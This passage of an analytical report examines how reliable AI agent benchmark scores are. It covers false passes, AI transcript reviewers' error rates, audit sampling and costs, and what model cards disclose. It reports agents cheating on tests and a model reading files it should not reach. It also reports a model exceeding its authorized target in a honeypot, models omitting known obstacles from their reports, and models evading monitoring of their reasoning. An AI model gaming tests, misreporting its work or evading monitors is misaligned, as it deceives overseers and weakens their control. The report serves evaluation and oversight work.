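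The correlation of 0.958 is therefore good evidence that faulty tasks hadn't badly distorted the overall ranking on Terminal-Bench. It is poor evidence against distortion from cheating, because Buchanan and colleagues compared the verdicts of two graders, and any agent that cheated both graders would have kept its rank.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because repairing a task can close a loophole, and then the agents that used it lose the most. Unequal errors also don't always change the ranking. When Cursor sealed its environment, Composer 2.5 lost more points than Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus was already ahead.

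### The buyer, the forecaster and the safety decision

A buyer choosing between agents mostly needs to know how they rank, and pass rates are often enough to make a shortlist. If one agent passes 80% of tasks and another passes 50%, and none of the second agent's passes are false, the first still ranks higher unless auditors overturn more than 37.5% of its passes. That is possible when the answers are online, but unlikely in a well-sealed test. When agents are only a few points apart, a buyer should want an audit of the runs or a trial on private tasks, which have no published answers.

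The number of false passes matters to a buyer even when it doesn't change the agents' ranking. In the worked example, the grader accepts 20 bad results per 100 runs from X and fewer than four from Y. A company can retry a task when it sees that the agent has failed, but it may not notice a false pass until the faulty code is in use. So a careful buyer might choose Y even if X had slightly higher audited success.

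For a forecaster, the trend matters more than the ranking of agents. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change how long the horizon takes to double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

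If newer models cheat more, the raw trend becomes too steep. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours under one scoring rule and 270 hours under another, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. At the original paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, changing the scoring rule makes a difference equal to roughly 32 months of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a forecast from early 2026 for the longest horizon at the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours and a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th). The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is below that range, and the higher one is far above it.

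Forecasters should also be wary of treating hours as an even scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

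METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. That should reduce the need to extrapolate, but it doesn't settle how to score a run in which the agent cheated. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

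A model's rank is of little use in deciding whether it is safe to release. That decision depends on whether its abilities could exceed a danger threshold, and underestimating them can be worse than overestimating them. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible way to avoid overstating a product's performance, but it lowers the estimate when a safety evaluator needs an upper bound on what the model might be able to do. The evaluator should therefore look at the higher figures too.

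METR based its safety judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three horizons. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That was reasonable given what METR had, but the benchmark scores may have audit gaps too. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

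METR took some reassurance from how openly the model cheated, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It added that a future model that showed much less cheating might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A safety evaluator would lose this information if the developer published only an audited score that counted cheating as failure.

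## How reliable is an audit, and what does it cost?

AI reviewers can read far more transcripts than people can, but they miss many problems and raise many false alarms. People therefore have to check a sample of runs, including some that no reviewer flagged, before the flags can be used to produce a reliable figure. A model can audit the tasks in a 500-task benchmark for $200 to $400, and that audit applies to every agent tested on the benchmark. Auditing the runs costs more, because estimating the share of false passes in a single result by hand takes roughly 42 to 63 hours, and each new result needs its own check.

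### One review, step by step

CAISI's rubric for each benchmark gives examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and has an "other" category for unexpected cases. Three different models review each transcript and list the numbers of the messages that support their flags, so a person can go straight to the relevant part of a long run. According to NIST, the models can also mark whether the cheating led directly to a pass. The person confirms or rejects each flag, and CAISI keeps the verdicts to test later versions of the rubric.

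CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the early reviewers were deliberately overzealous. CAISI asked them to flag, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. A person can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody rechecks a run that no reviewer flagged.

CAISI then revised the rubric wherever the flags were wrong or the three models disagreed. Some errors came from missing information. The models had difficulty determining from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. On hacking puzzles, they mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts but became much more reliable once they had the official write-ups.

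Other false alarms came from the instructions given to the agent. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up more details about the vulnerability online. But CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows that, forbids looking up analyses or exploit code, and states that the agent must use the specified vulnerability. Clearer rules like these also reduced the reviewers' false positives.

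Checking only flagged runs can't show how much the reviewers missed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) therefore advise evaluators to sample unflagged runs as well, in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They also recommend that human checkers judge runs before seeing the model's verdict, and that reviewer models quote the relevant passage, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

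### How accurate are AI reviewers?

An audit's accuracy depends heavily on what the reviewer has to find. Dubois and colleagues built a reviewer to detect agents that refuse to attempt a hacking puzzle. A search for words like "sorry" had missed many refusals. Their reviewer, a model with a four-category rubric, had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the researcher who built the reviewer also labelled the test cases.

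Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tried four harder questions. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review transcripts from five benchmarks for agents with access to the answer, answers that an agent could guess, unclear answer formats and broken tools. People checked 742 of the verdicts.

| Problem | Reviewer | Real cases found | Flags that were right |
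|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% |
| Guessable answer | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% |
| Guessable answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% |

Many of the errors came from not knowing what the benchmark was for. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often flagged their absence as a tool failure. On a customer-service benchmark, it mistook ordinary conversation for leaked answers. A rubric written for the specific benchmark, like CAISI's, should prevent some of these errors. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize their reviewers' performance, and they regard the results as a reasonable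 lower bound.

The reviewers also found real faults that people would probably have missed in a random check. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs and read two labels off the resulting graph. It never ran them, because both labels were in the plotting code.

When a flag from either model was enough, the two together found 75% of the cases of answer access, but only 37% of the flags were right. A stricter average of the two raised the share of correct flags to 64% but found only 39% of the cases.

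Even these figures may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because the people checking the final test set could see the models' verdicts. Some problems also leave no evidence in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues planted the full solution in the environment, the transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agent had access to it. Often the agent did the task honestly, and sometimes it failed as a result.

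### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

If evaluators know a reviewer's error rates, they can correct for them. Let $f$ be the true share of passes that are false, $s$ the share of false passes that the reviewer catches, and $c$ the share of sound passes that it wrongly flags. The share of passes it flags, $q$, is

$$q = fs + (1 - f)c$$

which gives

$$f = \frac{q - c}{s - c}$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of false passes, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and flags 11% of all passes. Then $f$ is 0.06 divided by 0.75, or 8%. In 1,000 passes, the numbers would be:

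| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Sound pass | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

About 42% of the audit's flags are wrong. A publisher who treats every flag as a false pass will report that 11% of passes are false, which is too high. One who has people check only the flagged passes will report 6.4%, which is too low. For an agent with a 70% pass rate and no false fails, true audited success is 64.4%, but the first method gives 62.3% and the second gives 65.5%.

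The correction depends on accurate estimates of the reviewer's error rates. With the same 11% of passes flagged, $f$ would be 10.4% if the reviewer wrongly flagged 3% of sound passes, and 4.2% if it wrongly flagged 8%. Mohl and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks, so error rates measured on one may not hold on another.

An audit can also produce a plausible total with a poor reviewer. Sonnet 4.6 found 42% of the cases of answer access and wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs. If 8% of passes involved answer access, a reviewer with those rates would flag about 8% of passes, but more than half of its flags would be wrong and it would miss more than half of the false passes.

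Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. CAISI found successful cheats in 0.3% of runs on Cybench. At that rate, if a reviewer caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs, about 95% of its flags would be false alarms.

### When the reviewer is related to the agent

An evaluator might use a model to review transcripts from the same model or a similar one. Dubois and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and cite four studies of this bias. They add that the bias varies by dataset, so evaluators should measure it on their own data. The bias doesn't prove that a model will overlook cheating by similar models, but the risk is serious enough to test for.

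A fairly small bias could decide a ranking. Suppose two agents each pass 70% of their runs, 15% of those passes are false, and one agent is related to the reviewer. The reviewer catches 80% of the unrelated agent's false passes but only 60% of the related agent's. If people then confirm the flags, audited success is 61.6% for the unrelated agent and 63.7% for the related one. This 2.1-point lead comes entirely from the reviewer's bias, and it is larger than the differences between the leaders on Terminal-Bench.

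Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to produce most of their test transcripts and to review them. Their accuracy tables don't separate a model's verdicts on its own runs from its verdicts on the other model's, so they can't show whether either model reviewed its own runs more leniently.

Using reviewers from several developers, as CAISI's averaging makes possible, should reduce the effect of any one model family's bias, but it won't remove blind spots that all the reviewers share. To find those, people need to check unflagged runs from every agent in the comparison and see whether the miss rate differs between agents. Asking the agents whether they cheated is no substitute, since AISI found that they don't reliably admit it.

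### An audit of 168 benchmarks

AI reviewers can also audit the tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built Auto Benchmark Audit and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They usually audited a sample of each benchmark's tasks. One AI agent collects the instructions, tests and reference answers. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects each task and reports any faults, with evidence and a suggested repair for each.

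The auditor has to imagine giving only the prompt to five experienced developers and judge whether most would write a solution that passes the tests. A task that is hard but clear has no fault. A fault is minor if a competent developer could overcome it with some work, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

The tool found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in agentic and tool-use benchmarks, and over 41% in both medicine and safety.

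Wang and colleagues tested the tool by comparing its findings with defects that other people had already identified in three benchmarks, and by having people rate a sample of its findings. Recall is the share of known defects the tool found, and precision is the share of its findings that were right. A finding is a strict match if it gives the same root cause as the known defect, and a partial match if it is in the right area but describes the problem differently.

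| Test | Recall, strict (with partial) | Precision, strict (with partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, 21 known defects | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| BixBench, 24 known defects | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| ScienceAgentBench, 12 known defects | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| People rate 56 major findings | – | 73% (91%) |
| People rate 30 minor findings | – | 63% (83%) |
| People rate 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, made with transcripts | – | 92% (96%) |

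(The first three rows used the older Claude Opus 4.6.)

The reported precision on Terminal-Bench is probably an underestimate, because the known defects came from repairs that the maintainers had proposed, and those repairs didn't cover every defect. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven other tasks by hand and judged eight right and one partly right.

The 25.7% is less certain than these tests suggest. People rated findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in medicine or safety, although those two fields contain 38% of the tasks with major faults. Some results in those fields look odd. The tool found major faults in 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, which means either that nearly all the tasks share a fault or that the tool misinterpreted the benchmark.

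For the coding benchmarks, the tool seems to report too few major faults. It found major faults in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 11.6% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while OpenAI found flaws in at least 16% and about 30%. Including minor faults raises the tool's figures to 11.4% and 31.1%. Much of the disagreement on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore be about which gaps a good developer can close and which make a task unfair.

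### What happened to the scores

Wang and colleagues also recalculated leaderboards without the flagged tasks, using audits in which the tool had read transcripts and test results too. Dropping every task with a major or minor fault raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, the leader's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they dropped only the tasks with major faults.

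The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their ranks, but some lower-ranked agents moved by as many as eight places. On Terminal-Bench 2, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed first, while the agent Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex rose from seventh to second. When Wang and colleagues dropped only the tasks with major faults, the top three on both leaderboards stayed the same. These shifts are compatible with the results of Buchanan and colleagues, who found that the overall order was stable among a much more varied group.

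Removing tasks that agents often fail raises the average score even if those tasks are merely hard, so a higher score doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were broken. Wang and colleagues found that the auditor also flagged many tasks the agent had passed, so it wasn't just flagging failures. But seeing an agent fail could still make the auditor more likely to flag the task.

Agents that had passed the faulty tasks gained less when those tasks were removed. ForgeCode's agent with GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 8.6 for Codex from nearly the same starting score. That would fit Terminal-Bench's finding that ForgeCode's agent had imported solutions in several runs, though an agent might also pass faulty tasks by guessing well.

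### Is it necessary to read transcripts?

People who rely on a benchmark score infer that the agent has the ability in question, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent will use it safely. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail can't confirm any of these inferences, because very different behaviour can produce the same result.

Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Two judge models read the failed runs with the airline's policy and the answer key, and people then checked every task. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

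Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10.0 of 25 after, so agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently. The judges stopped as soon as they saw that a run had passed, so this audit could only raise scores and couldn't have caught the undeserved passes that Zhu and colleagues found for an agent that did nothing.

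Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass rates, but the transcripts also showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them.

One objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that finds a shortcut has shown ability too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This reply is convincing when the shortcut is an answer left in the test environment, but weaker when the shortcut would be just as available and acceptable in real work.

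Another objection is that AI reviewers need reviewers of their own, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. This holds for refusals, but tests by Mohl and colleagues show it doesn't hold for every kind of problem. On τ-bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but about a third of GPT-5's 35 flags and a quarter of Sonnet's 33 were wrong.

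In practice, people make the final judgment in an audit, and they disagree too. A team at Amazon had independently examined the same 50 tasks as Kirgis and colleagues, and the two teams' verdicts matched on 41, compared with about 25 expected by chance. OpenAI's engineers and AI agents also gave different totals for SWE-Bench Pro, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had previously merged. Human labels are the best available standard, but a report that treats them as error-free will overstate its precision.

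Transcripts are less essential for finding faulty tests than for finding cheating, because an audit can find a good part of the faulty tests by reading the task alone. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on eight benchmarks with and without transcripts. On average, the audit without transcripts gave a major rating to 53% of the tasks that received one with transcripts.

### How many runs do people have to check?

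Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 runs, and evaluators expect about 15% of the passes to be false. To estimate that share within 5 points at 95% confidence, they would need a random sample of

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

if the number of passes were unlimited. With only 350 passes, each one checked removes a noticeable part of the uncertainty, so fewer are enough:

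$$n = \frac{196}{1 + 195/350} \approx 126$$

Published audits don't seem to report how long a person spends on each run. If we assume 20 to 30 minutes per run, auditing 126 runs takes 42 to 63 hours, or twice that if two people read each run.

A 5-point margin of error on the share of false passes becomes a 3.5-point margin on audited success, because only 70% of the runs passed. That is precise enough to show whether the gap between pass rate and audited success is large, but not to rank agents that are a point apart. Estimating the share within 1 point would require checking 327 of the 350 passes, so the evaluators might as well check them all.

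Estimating false fails, the failed runs whose work was actually good, requires a separate sample. If about 20% of the 150 failed runs were false fails, checking 44 of them would estimate that share to within 10 points, which is equivalent to 3 points of audited success. Checking both samples, 170 runs in total, would take 57 to 85 hours and give a combined margin of about 4.6 points.

AI reviewers can make an audit more precise without adding human checks. Suppose people can check 126 passes, using the reviewer that flags 11% of passes when 8% are false. They could read all of the roughly 39 flagged passes and a random 87 of the rest, then extrapolate from those 87 to all the unflagged passes. The margin of error would be about 2 points, compared with nearly 4 for a simple random sample of 126. The 2-point figure is approximate because the unflagged sample would contain only one or two false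 passes. Mohl and colleagues used a similar design, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark.

Problems may remain even when an audit finds none. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of real problems and the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ runs is $(1 - ps)^n$. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 75 clean transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of problems, and about 120 if an AI reviewer catches half. Readers therefore learn little from a report of no cheating unless it gives the number of runs checked.

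These calculations treat runs as independent. But if an agent attempts a task five times and the task has a loophole, all five passes may be false for the same reason. When agents attempt each task several times, evaluators should spread the sample across tasks, and the real margins of error will be wider than the calculated ones.

### What the work costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that average, 500 runs would cost about $920. If a reviewer is paid $60 an hour and takes 20 to 30 minutes per pass, checking 126 passes would cost $2,520 to $3,780, roughly three to four times as much as the 500 runs.

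For longer runs, an hour of human review is cheap compared with the run itself, but nobody can read such a long transcript in an hour. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that used 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task. Even at $0.50 per million tokens, Anthropic's discounted price for text that Opus 4.7 has recently processed, one run would cost $50 to $500.

An AI reviewer costs less than the agent it reviews because it reads the transcript once, while the agent reprocesses its growing history at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes about 5 million tokens, while the finished transcript has only 100,000. At Opus 4.7's prices, the agent's input costs about $3 after the discount for repeated text. A reviewer's input costs $0.50, or $1.50 for three reviewers. This supports Kirgis and colleagues' argument that log analysis is cheaper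 than extra runs, but using three reviewers for every run still adds noticeably to the bill.

Task audits by a model are much cheaper because publishers can share them. Wang and colleagues put the average cost at about $0.60 per task, with a range from $0.40 for a set of multimodal questions to $0.80 for computer-use tasks.

| Work | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model audits 500 tasks | Once per benchmark version | $200–400 |
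| People measure how many problems a reviewer catches | Once per reviewer and type of problem | 333–500 hours |
| Three models review a run of 100,000 tokens | For every run | About $1.50 |
| People check 126 passes | For every result | 42–63 hours |

(The hours assume 20 to 30 minutes per transcript.)

Measuring the catch rate takes so long because the reviewer has to be tested on real problems. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases, and if one run in ten has a problem, finding that many means reading about 1,000 transcripts. It makes no sense for a publisher to spend 333 hours or more calibrating a reviewer for a single result when a direct check takes at most 63 hours. A benchmark's maintainers could justify the work if many publishers then used the same reviewer. They would have to repeat it after switching to a new reviewer model because, as Dubois and colleagues note,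 models can respond differently to the same rubric.

The $200 to $400 for a task audit also excludes the cost of having people confirm the findings. The tool reported major faults in 85 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and at 20 to 30 minutes each, checking them would take another 28 to 43 hours. A task audit can also become outdated. Tasks can drift, as twelve in Terminal-Bench did, and CAISI warns that new models may find new ways to cheat on a benchmark that evaluators have already reviewed.

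## What do model cards and papers disclose today?

Developers disclose a fair amount about how they ran an agent benchmark but very little about whether the runs that passed had actually completed the task. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched the leading models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, respectively. Neither company published an audited success rate beside any of the six agent scores compared below. Some research papers disclose much more.

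A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from biological risk to coding scores. OpenAI puts the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the main table of scores in a launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Six scores and what came with them

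The table includes two benchmarks not mentioned earlier in this report. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. In ExploitBench, it has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

| Model and benchmark | Score | Run by | Harness | Transcripts reviewed | How cheating counts | Contamination | Corrected score |
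|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | Anthropic | Claude Code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Fable 5.1, DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.4% | Probably Anthropic | Not stated | Failed runs | Not stated | Tasks written from scratch | None |
| Fable 5.1, ProgramBench | 87.6% | Anthropic | mini-swe-agent | Not stated | Internet and decompiling forbidden, penalty not stated | Not stated | Only a reduced set, without 34 tasks |
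| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 100% | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Second test on recent vulnerabilities | None (39.0% on the second test) |

("Not stated" refers to the benchmark's own entry in Anthropic's card and to OpenAI's launch post.)

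The companies may have checked scores even where the entry is "not stated". Anthropic has written elsewhere that it doesn't trust a score until someone has read some transcripts, and OpenAI has publicly audited two benchmarks. But readers of these documents can't tell which scores were checked in these ways. The documents also cover only two companies, and Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may disclose more or less.

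Anthropic's entry for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the best. Fable 5.1 attempted each of the 66 tasks 15 times, for 990 runs, and Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Anthropic also compares its results for older models with those on the public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. This is good evidence that Anthropic's set-up doesn't inflate the pass rate. The comparison can't show how many passes were false, because both sets of runs used the same grader.

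The same goes for results from outsiders. Cursor measured Fable 5.1's score on its own CursorBench, and the company Proximal ran FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering tasks. When outsiders run a benchmark, the developer doesn't choose the settings, but any faults in the tests remain.

### Settings can move a score further than an audit

OpenAI reports in its launch post that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well agents learn to handle unfamiliar environments. In a footnote, OpenAI says it used its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real use. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded 62.7% with its standard harness. OpenAI's post does not mention the lower score.

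An auditor could confirm every success in both runs and the 37-point difference would remain, so reporting audited success does not remove the need to name the harness.

OpenAI doesn't state whether it ran GPT-6 Astra with production safeguards on Terminal-Bench, and this could change which model is ahead. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, which is within the range of chance given Anthropic's standard error. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and it scored 60.9%. If OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards, as it did on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos would be the fairer comparison and GPT-6 Astra would be behind. On two other benchmarks, OpenAI put Mythos's scores in the Fable column and explained this in a footnote.

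Companies also prompt their models differently. On FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether a patch is fit to merge, Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort because it made small edits to files outside the task. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but it reported the score without the instruction. OpenAI added a message telling GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and excess test files. It says the message resembles one in its Codex product and wasn't optimized for the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the extended set and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The message alone could explain this difference, and readers can give the lead less weight because both companies described what they did.

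Readers can also go wrong by comparing scores from the two companies' documents. Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, in Anthropic's card and 70.2% in OpenAI's table. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, while its own table uses the official settings on the subset of tasks that work offline. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is below Opus 5's score in Anthropic's card but above its score in OpenAI's table, and only the 70.2% in OpenAI's table is a proper comparison.

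Even a score on an outside index needs a version number. OpenAI's post gives GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave the same model about 57, presumably because the index had changed.

### Partial audits

Anthropic reviewed transcripts of failed runs on DeepSWE, where Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the six models in OpenAI's table. It found that Fable 5.1 had done some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than required, for example by checking inputs and raising errors, and that this work had failed hidden tests written for one reference solution. This conflicts with Epoch AI's description of DeepSWE's graders as checking behaviour without requiring a particular implementation.

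Anthropic doesn't say how many of Fable 5.1's failed runs were good work, which would help to settle this. To match GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, about a fifth of them would have to be, even if all of GPT-6 Astra's fails were genuine. That is possible, given the error rates that auditors have found on other benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra faced the same tests and probably lost some runs for the same reason. Anthropic also doesn't mention reviewing any passed runs. A review of fails alone can only suggest that a score is too low, and a developer has most reason to do one where its model did badly.

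The exclusions from ProgramBench are better documented. Anthropic removed 34 of the 200 tasks because their original programs scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, which is a sensible reason to distrust those tests. It scored the other 166 tasks using only the tests that the original programs pass. Anthropic applied the rule to all three of its models, so the exclusions don't single out the new one. Anthropic doesn't report a score for all 200 tasks. From the 87.6% on the 166 tasks, a reader can infer only that the full score would be between about 73% and 90%, ignoring the individual tests that Anthropic also dropped.

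Anthropic's SWE-bench Pro entry is the hardest to defend. Anthropic reports a score of 81.2%, averaged over five attempts, and briefly describes the tasks, but doesn't name the harness or say whether the agent could access the web or the repository's later history. Both details matter because Cursor had found an earlier Claude model looking up published fixes on this benchmark, and 81.2% is well above the share of tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered sound. OpenAI's launch post omits the benchmark.

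### Two ways to disclose contamination

Disclosing a possible problem with a result can be useful even if its effect hasn't been measured. ArXivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic used the June 2026 set, and the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs up to the same month. Anthropic writes that some of the abstracts may have got into the training data, that it hasn't verified this, and that it can't rule out some contamination. Readers then know that contamination may have raised Mythos 5.1's score of 91.3%. ProgramBench would merit a similar note, since its tasks include well-known open-source programs such as SQLite, whose source code may well be in the training data.

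OpenAI went further with ExploitBench. Exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the 100% score, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws dated June to August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time on this test.

The new test is most likely much harder, so the 61-point difference doesn't measure the effect of contamination. Some of the new flaws may not allow the required attack at all, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI adds that a limit of 300 turns held Sol back and that it reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The new test is still better evidence than the 100%, because it shows what the model can do with flaws it is unlikely to have seen in training.

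Each task in the new test asks the agent to exploit one specified flaw, but GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the runs. This is impressive, but under the task's terms it may be a false pass, like the CVE-Bench runs that crashed a server by generic means. OpenAI doesn't state how it scored GPT-6 Astra's runs that used the unknown flaws. The percentages would fit ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws, in which case each run is worth half a percentage point.

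### Cheating is in the safety chapters

Both companies test for cheating, but they report it under safety or alignment, separately from the scores it might affect. Anthropic's card has sections on reward hacking in training and on copying answers. Anthropic also discloses that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an outside tester's environment to read files it should not have reached. OpenAI built a honeypot from difficult problems in ExploitGym, another benchmark of software attacks, to test whether a model would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

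On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. If Sol also strayed from its target in the scored runs, some of its passes may be false, which would make the real improvement larger than 12.1 points. OpenAI reports both the cheating rate and the pass rate but doesn't connect them, and readers can't either, because the honeypot was a special test. OpenAI interprets the zero result fairly carefully. In a change log dated September 9, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

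Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode criticized an earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.6, for reporting close to 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. The Fable 5.1 card has four cyber capability tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) and omits Cybench, which has published solutions. Omitting it doesn't answer the criticism, which applies to any test where the agent could find a shortcut.

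The November cards continue to treat cheating as a safety topic. Anthropic's card for the newer Claude models has separate sections on reward hacking during training, impossible tasks and escapes from the test environment, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". It seems to concern a finding that Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the card's highlights: both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Anyone auditing their runs should therefore read the full transcript and not rely on the agent's closing summary. According to the same highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, so even the transcript may reveal less than it used to.

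### Research papers show that more is possible

*TensorBench* warns that two agents' pass rates are only upper bounds on task completion, which is a good example of modest disclosure. A developer that had reviewed the runs could add a similar warning to a model card in one sentence.

VAmoS, a study of voice agents, reports completion rates and ranks before and after exclusions, with the reason for each exclusion. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can use the original figures, and they can see whether the exclusions changed the ranking. Anthropic's ProgramBench entry gives the reason for exclusion but not the result before exclusions.

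Such papers are exceptions. According to a 2026 audit of robot benchmarks, researchers rarely report the automatic checker's error, so the omission isn't limited to companies that sell models.

### What a reader can work out

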